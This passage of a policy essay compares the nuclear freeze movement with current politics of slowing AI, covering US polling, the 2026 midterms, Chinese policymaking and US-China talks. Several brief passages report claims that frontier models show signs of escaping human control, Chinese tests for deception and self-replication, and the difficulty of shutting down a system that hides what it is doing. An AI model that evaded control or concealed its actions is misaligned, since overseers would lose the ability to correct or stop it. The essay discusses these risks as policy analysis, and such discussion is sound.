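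The following month, about 100 million Americans watched *The Day After*, the film that had depressed Reagan at a private screening. Stanley Feldman and Lee Sigelman's *The Political Impact of Prime-Time Television* (1985) surveyed people before and after the broadcast and found only modest effects on their political attitudes, though many had expected the film to transform the debate. Most viewers already feared nuclear war, and the film did not show which policy would prevent it. The network also followed the film with an interview in which Secretary of State George Shultz defended the administration's approach.

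Reagan did change course, though historians disagree about why. In January 1984 he gave a conciliatory speech about the Soviet Union, and in December 1987 he and Mikhail Gorbachev signed the treaty that eliminated their countries' intermediate-range missiles.

Lawrence Wittner's *Toward Nuclear Abolition* (2003) gives the peace movement much of the credit for moving the Reagan administration towards arms talks, and Jeffrey Knopf's *Domestic Society and International Cooperation* (1998) also argues that protest had this effect. In November 1981, weeks after some 300,000 people had demonstrated in Bonn, Reagan offered to cancel new American missiles in Europe if the Soviet Union scrapped its own. Allied governments had wanted negotiations to calm their voters. In 1983, several moderate Democrats in Congress added to the pressure by supporting the MX missile in return for a more flexible American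 negotiating position.

But those talks produced no agreement, and in November 1983 the Soviet Union walked out of the negotiations on missiles in Europe. The treaty became possible only after Gorbachev took power in 1985, accepted intrusive inspections and stopped tying a deal on these missiles to limits on American missile defence. By then the freeze movement had lost much of its strength.

Others emphasize Reagan's own views. Paul Lettow's *Ronald Reagan and His Quest to Abolish Nuclear Weapons* (2005) argues that Reagan had hated nuclear weapons for decades. Beth Fischer's *The Reagan Reversal* (1997) notes that his tone changed more than a year before Gorbachev came to power, and attributes this largely to how frightened he became of nuclear war in the autumn of 1983. But his January 1984 speech also fits the theory that he was worried about voters, because it came at the start of an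 election year.

The dates suggest that the nuclear freeze movement helped to bring Reagan to the negotiating table and that Gorbachev made an agreement possible. Without his own convictions, Reagan might well have listened to the advisers who distrusted such a deal. Neither government adopted the freeze. In 1984, the one national election that might have tested the movement, the Democratic candidate, Walter Mondale, supported a freeze and lost 49 of the 50 states.

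Polls had already shown that support for a nuclear freeze was conditional. In May 1982 a New York Times/CBS News poll found that about seven in ten Americans favoured a freeze, but most opposed one that would leave the Soviet Union stronger.

### What Americans tell pollsters about AI

Most Americans thought AI was advancing too quickly even before the alarming events of 2026. In February, Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reported that 63 per cent held this view, while 2 per cent said "too slowly". Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reported figures of 64 and 8 per cent from an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adates conducted on 24–28 September. The Mythos model, the break-in at Hugging Face and the AI companies' own slowdowns all came between the two surveys. These events do not seem to have persuaded many people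 who were previously content with the pace, though the comparison is rough because Pew recorded 16 per cent as "not sure" and almost everyone in the AP-NORC poll gave an opinion.

More people want AI to slow down than want it to stop, as CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found in September. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, found the same when it offered adults four options for what American companies should do. Forty-seven per cent wanted companies to slow down, and 30 per cent wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. Eighty-six per cent would require companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development.

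In the same survey, 73 per cent were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. But when they had to choose, 52 per cent were more worried about people using AI to do harm and 33 per cent about AI agents acting on their own. Tighter security alone might satisfy the larger group.

Superintelligence is also unpopular. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reported in October that more than half of American voters opposed companies building it. About two-thirds supported the Sanders and Casar bill for a pause and a ban, according to *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (Common Dreams, 2026). A year earlier, the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that campaigns for such a ban, found that just under two-thirds of adults would support an immediate pause until developers proved advanced AI safe.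 Most respondents also expected someone to build superhuman AI anyway.

British respondents have given similar answers. In a YouGov poll for ControlAI in January 2025, 60 per cent supported outlawing the development of AI smarter than humans. Campaigners paid for some of these surveys and may have chosen wording that favoured their position, but pollsters with no stake have also found plenty of caution.

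Few people vote on this opinion. In May 2026, nearly eight in ten registered voters told Fox News that government action on AI regulation was extremely or very urgent (Balara, 2026, *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*), but the pollsters had raised the subject. On election day in November, about four in ten voters named the economy as the country's most important issue and about three in ten named the state of democracy (PBS News, 2026, *The economy and the state of democracy are voters’ top issues*). That left about three in ten for all other issues combined, including immigration, health care and AI.

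### How answers change when China comes up

Opponents of regulation often argue that it would help China, and several pollsters have put some version of this to voters. Balara (2025), in *Voters say go slow on AI development*, reported a Fox News survey of registered voters from December 2025. Swartz (2026), in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety*, described a Change Research survey of 2,702 registered voters from 3–7 April 2026. TechNet's *National Tracking Poll* (2025), by a technology industry group, covered 1,978 registered voters in November. America's New Majority Project, which the former Republican Speaker Newt Gingrich founded, published an undated survey. Their questions were very different:

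| Source | What respondents considered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Balara | Careful development to manage risks, or rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China | About 80% careful, 20% rapid |
| Swartz | Stricter rules, even if China might take the lead | A majority for stricter rules |
| TechNet | Whether they would be concerned if adversaries like China were winning the AI race | 69% would be |
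| America's New Majority Project | Developing AI as quickly as possible, after thinking about China becoming the leader | 33%, described as a 14% increase |

TechNet's respondents could express concern without giving anything up, so the result is compatible with the other three. If the increase in the last row means percentage points, support for maximum speed rose from about 19 to 33 per cent once people thought about China. The same people answered twice, and some may have guessed which answer was expected the second time. Even then, two-thirds did not choose to go as fast as possible.

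These surveys suggest that a smaller majority still favours caution when China is mentioned. Gallup's findings were similar. It found that 88 per cent of Democrats and 79 per cent of Republicans would keep rules on AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, while 85 per cent of adults agreed that countries were competing over AI. But Swartz noted that in March 2025 a majority also supported keeping America's lead and slowing China down. Pew Research Center (2026) found in June that 43 per cent thought it extremely or very important for the United States to lead the world in AI, while 22 per cent thought it not too important or not important at all.

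In that survey, three times as many people thought China was ahead as thought the United States was. People who think China is ahead should be less swayed by warnings that rules would give up America's lead, but they may be easier to persuade that the United States must catch up.

Pollsters have asked much less about an agreement with China. In June 2024 the AI Policy Institute, a non-profit that favours caution, gave voters two options for using America's lead in AI, TIME reported. Half wanted to prevent any country from building a powerful AI system, through safety restrictions and testing requirements, and 23 per cent wanted to build one as fast as possible and get decisively ahead of Beijing. The first option would limit every country, but it assumes that America can impose the limits from a position of strength, whereas an agreement would need Beijing's consent.

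Distrust of China is an obvious obstacle. In the survey by America's New Majority Project, 74 per cent of respondents did not trust the Chinese Communist Party to comply with an agreement to limit AI, and among Democrats the figure was 66 per cent. These respondents could still support an agreement, because arms control is meant for governments that distrust each other. Reagan promoted his missile treaty with the Russian proverb "trust, but verify". A better test of support would ask half the respondents about an agreement with inspections, described in the question, and the other half about one without them.

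### Experiments on messages

In *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends* (2019), Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe surveyed 2,000 American adults and tested whether messages about competition with China over military AI changed their preferences. Randomly chosen groups read a nationalist argument for American leadership, a warning about the dangers of an arms race, or an appeal to common humanity. On the whole, the messages had little effect. But those who read about the dangers agreed more strongly with cooperating with China than with investing more in military AI, whereas the other groups supported both about equally.

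Most people evidently did not think they had to choose. A campaign for restraint may therefore achieve more by explaining how a race undermines cooperation than by praising cooperation, which voters already like. The survey dates from 2018, when few Americans had used anything like today's AI.

Real campaigns also face opponents who respond. Dennis Chong and James Druckman exposed people to rival arguments in *Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies* (2007) and found that strong arguments on both sides tended to move people back towards the views they would have held anyway. A message that moves opinion by ten points in a survey may move it much less once an industry group spends millions of dollars responding.

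### The superintelligence statement and the protests

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that developers could build it safely and control it, and until the public firmly supported building it. Scher and colleagues write that tens of thousands of people signed the statement within months. The best-known signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Prince Harry, Steve Bannon and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser.

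Bannon and Rice rarely support the same cause, so having both as signatories made it harder to dismiss the ban as one party's project. All the signatories could agree to the statement because it was short and did not say who would enforce the ban or what would happen if China refused. The treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted supplies those details, but they accept that the political will for it does not yet exist.

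Protests against advanced AI have been tiny compared with those of the nuclear freeze movement, so politicians have little reason to fear them. In September 2025 the activist Guido Reichstadter held a hunger strike outside Anthropic's offices in San Francisco. A photograph in Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) shows a small group with signs outside New York's City Hall before a council hearing on AI safety.

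Far more people have mobilised against data centres. Residents who vote against a data centre can often stop it, whereas the town meetings that endorsed the nuclear freeze in 1982 could only advise Washington.

### The midterm elections of November 2026

The AI industry entered the elections with a great deal of money. Its largest campaign group was Leading the Future, a network of super PACs (committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums if they do not coordinate with candidates). Its backers included the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. According to *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026), they wanted to block state regulation of AI and punish lawmakers who pushed for it. Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First, a rival network that supports regulation.

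In *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, Sledge (2026) calculated from campaign finance records that the two networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries. More than two-fifths of this, $21.3 million, went on a single candidate, Alex Bores, who had written an AI regulation bill in New York's legislature and was running for Congress in Manhattan. He lost the Democratic primary in June. Other legislators could have concluded that regulating AI was dangerous for their careers, but Bores told Sledge that the spending had "really served to elevate the issue of AI".

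Leading the Future became more careful after that. By 26 October it had spent only $7.4 million on general election races, although it reported that it still had $34 million. According to Sledge, AI super PACs had put 5 per cent of their direct spending into contested general election races.

Democrats, meanwhile, had started to campaign against the industry. Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026) found advertisements about AI or the accountability of technology companies in 136 federal and governors' races, worth about $60 million by some estimates. From 2020 to 2024, by its count, Democrats and their allies had run only two advertisements that mentioned Big Tech. The group, which campaigns against large technology companies, argues that candidates would not have spent this money without testing the message first. That is reasonable, but the spending averaged less than $450,000 a race.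 The advertisements most often focused on the cost of living or political corruption, which candidates linked to technology companies and data centres, and only some warned about the dangers of AI itself.

Democrats won both houses of Congress easily. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reported that most Republicans backed by AI super PACs lost, and quoted Public First calling the result "a crushing blow to the AI industry’s anti-regulatory efforts". Most of those candidates might have lost anyway, because Republicans lost across the country.

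Analysts disagree about how much AI affected the outcome of the 2026 midterms. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) argues that anger over data centres helped Democrats win. *A generative election* (Merchant, 2026) counts AI among the biggest losers of the night. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Hashim, 2026) argues that AI played a part but did not decide people's votes outside some local races and ballot measures.

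Hashim's view fits the poll of voters' priorities better. AI may still have tipped some close races, since an issue can matter to a few voters without being the most important one for many. Chow and Merchant's best evidence is the 41 local ballot measures on data centres, all but one of which ended in a moratorium, a ban or some other restriction. Voters were answering a single question, with no candidate or party to confuse the result. However, the places that held these votes were probably unusually hostile to data centres.

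### Why support for rules may not become support for an agreement

The ballot measures could slow American AI more than any federal law has. Hashim cites a Goldman Sachs warning that short-term moratoria might affect about 45 per cent of planned growth in data centre capacity. But developers may build elsewhere, and a town that rejects a data centre cannot ask Beijing for anything in return. If moratoria spread, American companies would slow down without China having to make any commitment.

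Many voters also want protection from problems that an agreement with China would not change. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about eight in ten adults in the AP-NORC poll thought it highly important for the government to protect workers, roughly as many as wanted it to keep AI under human control. Congress could respond with help for people who lose their jobs, lower electricity bills and safety tests for new models, and voters might then feel that politicians had dealt with AI, even without an agreement. But slightly under half of adults thought competing with China was highly important, so an agreement might not meet strong resistance.

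It is also harder to win enough votes for an international agreement than for a domestic law. Hashim expects Congress to pass a law in early 2027 that sets tough safety standards and requires the most powerful models to be tested and approved. If Democrats hold 56 seats in the Senate, as seemed possible the morning after the election, they will need four Republicans to overcome a filibuster. A treaty requires two-thirds of the senators voting, or 11 Republicans if all 100 vote. The president can make some agreements without the Senate, but his successor can usually abandon them. Congress also cannot negotiate with China if the president refuses, even if polls show public support for an agreement.

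A domestic law could help a later negotiation. If American regulators already inspected the largest training runs, they would know how to check a shared limit, and Chinese officials would have some evidence that Washington was serious about one. But the law could also reduce America's bargaining power, because Beijing would gain less by matching a limit that the United States had already accepted.

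Public support for an agreement may come only after leaders have negotiated one. When Kennedy announced the Partial Test Ban Treaty in 1963, a large majority of letters to Congress opposed it. He and a citizens' committee campaigned for the treaty over the summer, and by September polls showed about 80 per cent in favour. The Senate approved it by 80 votes to 19. Many campaigners worry about the public's readiness to follow its leaders, but in this case it helped the cause of restraint.

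### How a popular cause can become partisan

AI has not yet divided Americans as climate change has. *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reports that Republicans had a small advantage on the issue in a mid-September New York Times/Siena poll. Two weeks later, an AP-NORC poll found the parties about level, with 23 per cent trusting the Democrats on AI, 21 per cent the Republicans and 39 per cent neither. *Most Say Trump, Congress Don’t Take AI Risks Seriously* (Political Wire, 2026) cites a Reuters/Ipsos poll in which most respondents thought both the Trump administration and Congress were taking the risks too lightly.

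Most Democrats and Republicans favour AI safety, but they split over Trump's AI policy. *Trump and AI* (2026), a survey of 1,007 likely voters on 15–16 September, found that 80 per cent of Democrats and 73 per cent of Republicans put safety ahead of innovation. Yet 40 per cent of Republicans approved of Trump's AI policy, compared with 4 per cent of Democrats. Another 42 per cent of Republicans were unsure. If Trump and the Democrats spend 2027 fighting over a safety law, many of these unsure Republicans may decide that safety rules are a Democratic cause.

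Something like this happened with global warming. In *Party Cues in the News* (2021), Eric Merkley and Dominik Stecula traced part of the growth in Republican scepticism to news coverage full of messages from Democratic politicians. Republican voters learned the Democrats' position and moved away from it. Tech Oversight, having found what may be a winning message, urges Democrats to "step on the gas". That could help pass a law in the new Congress, but it would be risky for an agreement that needs the support of Republican senators and must survive future Republican presidents.

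Some campaigners are trying to keep both parties involved. Public First, led by a former Republican congressman and a former Democratic one, supports candidates from both. Hashim thinks that the scale of the defeat will make Republicans in Congress more willing to defy Trump, and that Trump might sign a law he would have refused a year earlier.

A Republican president would also have an advantage in winning public support for an agreement. In *Hawks, Doves, and Peace* (2019), Michaela Mattes and Jessica Weeks tested the old saying that only Nixon could go to China. They found that American voters were more willing to accept conciliation from a leader with a hawkish reputation than from a dovish one. Trump would probably lose fewer votes over a deal with Xi than a Democrat would, and Democrats who had campaigned for AI safety would find the deal awkward to oppose.

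## How Beijing can be persuaded, and by whom

Even if American voters and a president wanted an agreement, the Chinese government would have to want one too. Campaigners cannot persuade it by the methods they use in Washington and London. For example, the authorities would soon shut down an independent group that organised protests against official AI policy. But Chinese officials take ideas from people outside government, including, since about 2020, some about the dangers of advanced AI.

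### How China makes AI policy

The Communist Party's leaders set priorities in speeches, five-year plans and the decisions of large party meetings, often in only a sentence or two. Ministries and regulators then decide how to carry them out. The Cyberspace Administration of China, which polices the internet, led the first binding rules on AI, while the science ministry has dealt more with research and ethics. In 2023 or 2024 the leaders asked the National Development and Reform Commission, the state's main economic planner, to coordinate AI policy. Sheehan explains in *China is getting worried about AI & jobs* that the leaders did not want to leave AI mainly to a regulator that specialised in controlling online content.

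State-backed laboratories, such as the Shanghai AI Laboratory, test models and publish policy proposals. Companies try to influence the wording of rules. According to *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* (Sheehan, 2024), academics sit on government advisory committees and often have a stronger voice than their American counterparts, partly because Chinese executives are less willing and less able to lead a public debate.

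The rules on recommendation algorithms, which choose what people see in news and video apps, show how an idea becomes an official text. Sheehan (2023), in *China’s AI Regulations and How They Get Made*, started from the finished regulation and worked backwards:

- **2017:** The party turned against the news apps of ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, because algorithms were deciding what people read. State media began to use the term "algorithmic recommendation" during this dispute.
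- **December 2020:** The party's Central Committee called for measures on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes.
- **August 2021:** The Cyberspace Administration published a draft.
- **December 2021:** Four agencies issued the final rules. Companies had to register any algorithm that could influence public opinion and disclose how they had trained it.

China's rules on recommendation algorithms began with the party's fear of losing control of the news. Journalists and academics had also documented how algorithms pushed food-delivery workers to take risks on the road, and officials added protections for these workers to the rules. The critics succeeded by attaching their concern to a regulation that the party already wanted. Companies can also influence regulation. Tencent popularised the neutral phrase "deep synthesis", which regulators used instead of "deepfakes" in their next set of rules.

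Vague rules can also become stricter with time. A duty to label AI-generated content first appeared in 2021, but officials hardly enforced it then, and regulators settled the details only in autumn 2025. An official statement about keeping AI under human control could therefore lead to real regulation, although many such statements do not.

After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, China's leaders worried more about catching up, and the Cyberspace Administration greatly weakened its draft rules on chatbots. The Carnegie Endowment's *China's AI Policy in the DeepSeek Era* (2025) divides Chinese policy into four periods and finds that the government tightens control when it feels confident about its technology and economy. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model close to the best American ones in early 2025, leaders promised to improve the country's AI laws. Four periods are too few to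 establish a pattern, but if it holds, American measures that convince Chinese leaders they are falling behind will also make them less willing to regulate.

### From scientists' warnings to Xi's speeches

Gao Wen, who runs a major Chinese AI laboratory, lectured the party's Politburo on AI before co-writing a 2021 paper about machines that improve themselves. He and his co-authors argued that the result would be catastrophic unless people took countermeasures. That September the science ministry's advisory committee, led by the policy scholar Xue Lan, published ethical norms, one of which was to ensure that AI is "always under human control". President Xi Jinping used almost the same words in his Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023.

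This is the clearest sign that the scientists' concern reached the top leadership, but the phrase is too common to prove that Xi took it from them. Its meaning is also uncertain. Chinese leaders had said for years that AI must be "controllable", and Sheehan thinks they mainly meant that the Chinese state should control it. The Chinese word *anquan* can mean either safety or security, so a call for AI *anquan* may refer to runaway machines, hackers or politically sensitive content. In July 2024, the party's leaders called for a system to oversee AI *anquan*. They listed it with food safety, drug safety and biosecurity, and dealt with online content elsewhere, so they evidently had large public disasters in mind, though not necessarily machines that escape control.

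Xi repeated the phrase about human control at Shanghai's World AI Conference in July 2026, where he also asked for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response (Xi, 2026, *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*). In the next sentence of the speech, he called on countries to oppose "placing one country's security over that of others", evidently referring to American chip controls. He wanted AI to advance "with both speed and stability". On his visit to Washington that September, he said again that AI must stay under human control (SCSP, 2026, *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*). He did not propose slowing AI development on either occasion.

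The strongest official language appeared in November in the party's theory journal, *Qiushi*. Qing Yuan (2026) wrote in *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to respond to the practical challenges of global AI governance") that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints. Qing Yuan added that during an intelligence explosion, AI could develop goals that differ from what people expect and might even threaten human survival. The journal's website repeated the passage eleven days later in *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (Qiushi, 2026).

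According to jacquesthibs, Sheehan knows of no stronger statement about existential risk in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. Some readers treat the statement as the journal's own opinion, and some take the Chinese term to mean a looser "burst" of intelligence. The repetition suggests at least that the editors did not consider the passage a mistake. But Qing Yuan did not ask anyone to slow down. The article recommends starting cooperation with less sensitive subjects, such as weather warnings, public health and disaster relief, because governments do not trust each other enough to agree on military AI or joint risk assessments.

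Chinese scientists disagree about the danger of AI. At the 2024 World AI Conference, Gao described human-level AI as a distant possibility, while Andrew Yao and Zhou Bowen, the director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, wanted researchers to shift urgently towards safety. Worried scientists have found official outlets for their views. In January 2026 the party's main newspaper, the *People's Daily*, published an interview about superintelligence with Zeng Yi, who runs a safety institute in Beijing (Peng and Zeng 2026, *为何全球关注超级人工智能*).

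Safety research has grown as well. Concordia AI's *State of AI Safety in China* (2025) found that Chinese researchers had more than doubled their output of frontier safety papers in a year. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory published tests of leading Chinese and foreign models for seven dangers, including cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, deception and self-replication. It set a yellow line for early warning and a red line for unacceptable risk. No model crossed a red line, but the laboratory could not rule out that most had crossed the yellow line for biological and chemical risks. Models have improved greatly since then, so the results are reassuring only about the models tested. The tests do show that Chinese scientists can test for the same dangers as their American and British counterparts.

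China's leading companies published relatively little safety work in the years Sheehan studied, and some are pursuing the self-improving AI that Gao warned about. Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist has called AI that improves itself "a very plain idea". jacquesthibs has the impression that many people in these companies now expect AI to match humans but not to far surpass them. If so, they have little reason to fear losing control of it.

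### What Chinese experts think of a slowdown

The Chinese government at first did not respond to the American debate about slowing down AI, although mainstream media covered some of the appeals from American AI companies in June and July 2026. The government reacted only when Dario Amodei's essay of 12 September combined a call for pacing with demands for tighter restrictions on China.

Sheehan and Zhuang examined the official reaction and the wider discussion among Chinese technology and policy experts. State newspapers wrote little about pacing itself and objected mainly to what they saw as a two-step plan, in which the United States would first hold back Chinese companies and then use its lead to set global safety rules. They also accused American companies of exaggerating the Chinese threat to justify enormous spending and rules that would keep out smaller competitors.

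Away from the official media, many sceptics questioned Amodei's motives, and others doubted that a slowdown could work. A better explanation of inspections might satisfy someone who thinks a slowdown is impractical, but not someone who thinks its purpose is to keep China second. Some influential members of China's AI policy community told Sheehan and Zhuang that they were increasingly worried about frontier risks and interested in pacing as a response. Such remarks are hard to check, and people who talk to an American think tank may be unusually open to cooperation, but the remarks are still evidence against the claim that nobody in China would consider a slowdown.

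Chinese readers do not dismiss every warning from an American company. In January, months before the dispute, the popular WeChat account AI Era published a faithful summary of another essay by Amodei about AI risk. It called him "gentle and elegant", according to *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (Duff, 2026).

Another reason many people in China find the most extreme warnings remote is that they trust the state to deal with a dangerous machine. The Straits Times' *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026) describes the response they might expect, in which officials pull the plug, shut down the internet and round up whoever was responsible. That might work if the system were in a Chinese data centre and somebody noticed the danger in time. It would be much less effective against copies running abroad or a system that hid what it was doing.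 Advocates may therefore persuade more people in China by testing whether an emergency shutdown would work than by repeating that superintelligence could kill everyone.

### Why safety sounds like containment

The suspicion that safety is an excuse to hold China back has some basis in what Americans have said. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that Amodei, in his essay, asked Washington to tighten chip controls and stop Chinese companies from renting computing power in other countries. In May, Anthropic had published two scenarios for 2028. In the one it preferred, the United States had a commanding lead. In the other, China was about level with it and authoritarian governments led in AI. ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition* compares the company's beliefs to religious doctrine. A Chinese official could reasonably conclude from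 these documents that Anthropic would want China to stay behind even if the safety problem were solved.

American officials' language has made matters worse. In 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick defended chip sales by saying they would get Chinese developers "addicted to the American technology stack". openDemocracy's *China's AI optimism is rooted in the fear of falling behind* explains that this recalled the nineteenth-century Opium Wars, when Britain used force to keep selling the drug in China. The remark made even a policy that eased the restrictions sound hostile.

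Supporters of chip controls have a serious reply, which is that without controls America's lead would shrink and Washington would be more afraid to pause. Amodei argued that American companies can slow down only as far as that lead allows. But a pause that keeps America ahead appeals less to Beijing. *Does China agree with US AI safety fears?* (The News International, 2026) quoted an analyst who said that China was "definitely not receptive" to a pause designed by American companies and saw AI as a core part of its sovereignty.

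China has taken a similar view of nuclear weapons. In 1963 it denounced the Partial Test Ban Treaty as a fraud that protected the existing nuclear powers, and it carried out its first nuclear test the next year. It signed the treaty banning all nuclear tests in September 1996, two months after its last test. When the first Trump administration invited China to join US-Russian arms talks, a senior Chinese diplomat replied in July 2020 that China would be happy to take part once the United States had cut its arsenal to China's level. In January 2025, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated that China had about 600 warheads and the United States about 3,700 in its military stockpile.

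These episodes suggest that China resists limits that would fix its inferiority but may accept an equal rule once it can comply without giving up much. Its response to an AI limit would therefore depend heavily on the limit's design. A freeze on each country's stock of advanced chips would preserve the American advantage. A shared ceiling on the size of training runs would apply the same number to both countries, and might restrict American companies more because they have more chips. The gap between Chinese and American models is also much smaller than the gap between the two countries' nuclear arsenals, which may make equal limits easier to accept. But a Chinese government that expects to catch up soon has a reason to wait, as it did with nuclear tests.

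### Arguments that begin with China's own problems

Kyle Chan, who writes about Chinese industrial policy, thinks Chinese policymakers must see AI safety as a domestic priority rather than a foreign demand. In *How China became climate-pilled*, Chan (2026) draws a parallel with climate policy and dates the turning point there to the late 2000s. Before then, many Chinese officials saw climate limits mainly as a threat to a developing country's growth. Chan believes they now accept that climate change is real and that China should help stop it.

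One weakness of the comparison is that slower AI development would not bring China the rewards that clean energy did. Clean energy reduced its dependence on imported oil and gas, and gave it huge export industries in solar panels, batteries and electric cars. China might earn money and prestige from safety testing or secure AI products, but these would do more to encourage safer development than slower development.

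Chinese scientists are probably the best messengers, because they already advise the government and are hard to accuse of wanting America to win. Carnegie Endowment (2025) traces China's counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes to years of manoeuvring by Chinese experts, some of whom had been worried since the late 2010s. Foreigners can help by giving them evidence. In May 2026 analysts at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a think tank with close ties to the intelligence service, cited the International AI Safety Report and Anthropic's Mythos model when warning about loss of control. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, from Concordia AI's newsletter, summarises their essay and several others from the days around Trump's visit to Beijing.

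Misuse by criminals and terrorists was a common theme in these essays. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that AI could give small groups new abilities to carry out cyberattacks and biological attacks, and that one country might mistake a malfunction for a deliberate attack by the other. She thought a sweeping agreement was unrealistic and preferred narrow cooperation on testing, shared exercises and incident warnings. The argument about misuse suits a government that puts public order first, and Beijing need not believe in superintelligence to accept it. However, safeguards against misuse, like the proposals from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, would not slow development.

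Treating Beijing as an equal matters as much as choosing which danger to discuss. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University wanted China and the United States to exchange incident reports and testing methods, but wrote that China would not accept "being folded passively into" rules that Washington alone had defined. She also warned against using AI security as an excuse to restrict ordinary civilian technology. Americans who want Chinese companies to accept inspections should therefore expect to offer the same access in return.

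Chinese state media already use one of the main arguments for restraint. Two days after Amodei's essay, the *Global Times* wrote that no winner could escape the risks of AI (Chen, 2026, *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*). The newspaper was criticising American policy, but its point applies equally to a Chinese system that escaped control. Chinese scientists could quote the article at home without seeming to repeat an American idea.

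### Jobs and public opinion

Concern about jobs shows how quickly official attitudes to an AI risk can change. In early 2024, Sheehan asked roughly a dozen Chinese experts who inform AI policy to rank seven risks, and employment came sixth. When he asked again in early 2026, employment and misinformation were almost level at the top, far ahead of the other risks. Sheehan calls these surveys very unscientific, but the results fit what was happening elsewhere. They also imply that catastrophic risk, which was on the list, was not among the experts' main worries.

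One cause of the change was a public outcry over driverless taxis. In June 2024 a taxi company in Wuhan published a letter accusing technology companies of "snatching the rice bowls" of drivers. The letter spread widely on social media, especially after one of Baidu's driverless taxis hit a pedestrian. Several well-placed people separately told Sheehan that the outcry had made officials take job losses seriously. The government's AI+ plan of 2025 called for assessments of how AI would affect employment, and the five-year plan of March 2026 promised to address the problem. In one Beijing case, an arbitrator ruled that a company had broken labour law by dismissing a worker because AI could do the job.

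Ordinary people can influence AI policy when their anger looks like a threat to social stability. They cannot easily turn that anger into a lasting campaign, because the authorities censor online discussion and are especially wary of collective action. Officials may also try to calm the public instead of changing the policy. The state-run *Science and Technology Daily* wrote in 2026 that both AI and anxiety about technology must be controllable.

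Most of the Chinese public is not asking for a slowdown. In a 2024 Ipsos survey, 83 per cent of Chinese respondents said that products using AI had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39 per cent of Americans. The true Chinese figure may be lower, because Ipsos's online samples in China are more urban and better educated than the population. National pride is part of the reason for this optimism. According to openDemocracy, many people see the founders of Huawei and DeepSeek as heroes who defended the country against American restrictions. However, the Jamestown Foundation's *PRC Elites Voice AI Skepticism* reported in November 2025 that more academics, engineers and commentators were questioning the rush into AI.

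Job losses may be the easiest argument for Chinese leaders to accept, but an advocate who relies on it may win slower adoption of AI without any limit on frontier development. The AI+ plan includes concerns about employment, yet it promotes AI throughout the economy. A government can also make it harder to dismiss workers while its laboratories train larger models.

### Real concern or tactics

Some American analysts think that Beijing talks about AI safety mainly to gain an advantage. Wong and Fedasiuk (2026) describe its diplomacy as an offensive in *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership*. Support for global rules wins friends among developing countries and makes American export controls look selfish, and it commits Beijing to little as long as the rules remain vague. Xi's July speech fits this reading well, since it combined remarks on safety with 5,000 training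 places for developing countries and praise for a new international AI organisation based in Shanghai. Sheehan likewise notes that China had a reason to sign the 2023 Bletchley Park declaration whether or not it shared the fears expressed there, because it did not want to be left out of writing the rules.

One reason to think the concern is real is that Chinese scientists were writing about catastrophic risks in 2021, before the subject had much diplomatic value. Another is that *Qiushi* is written in Chinese and mainly for party officials, so it would be an odd place for a message aimed only at foreigners. But the article was about global governance and also attacked export controls, and its editors must have known that foreign analysts would read it.

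Both readings can be true, because a government may fear an accident and also use that fear to embarrass its rival. More speeches and declarations will not settle the question, nor will demands to end chip controls, because a sincere government and a cynical one would both make them. Actions that require China to sacrifice something are more informative. China already requires companies to assess chatbots before releasing them to the public, largely to keep out forbidden political content. If regulators added compulsory tests for loss of control and for help with biological weapons and cyberattacks, and delayed a leading Chinese model that failed, the tactical reading would be much harder to defend. Telling Washington about an embarrassing accident, or continuing safety talks during a quarrel over Taiwan, would have the same effect.

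Chan applies the same reasoning to climate change, arguing that if China cared only about energy security, it would not work so hard to move away from coal, which it has in abundance. The nearest equivalent in AI would be a regulator that made Zhipu wait for outside tests before letting a model train its own successor.

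## What brought the United States and China to AI talks in 2026

American and Chinese officials have begun talks on AI twice. The first attempt, in 2024, ended after one meeting. The second began with a summit in Beijing in May 2026, and by the end of September the two governments had agreed to hold a dialogue and set up an incident channel. Readers can use the public dates and official texts to check which routes to influence could have produced this result, but the internal papers that might settle the question are not public.

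### One meeting in Geneva

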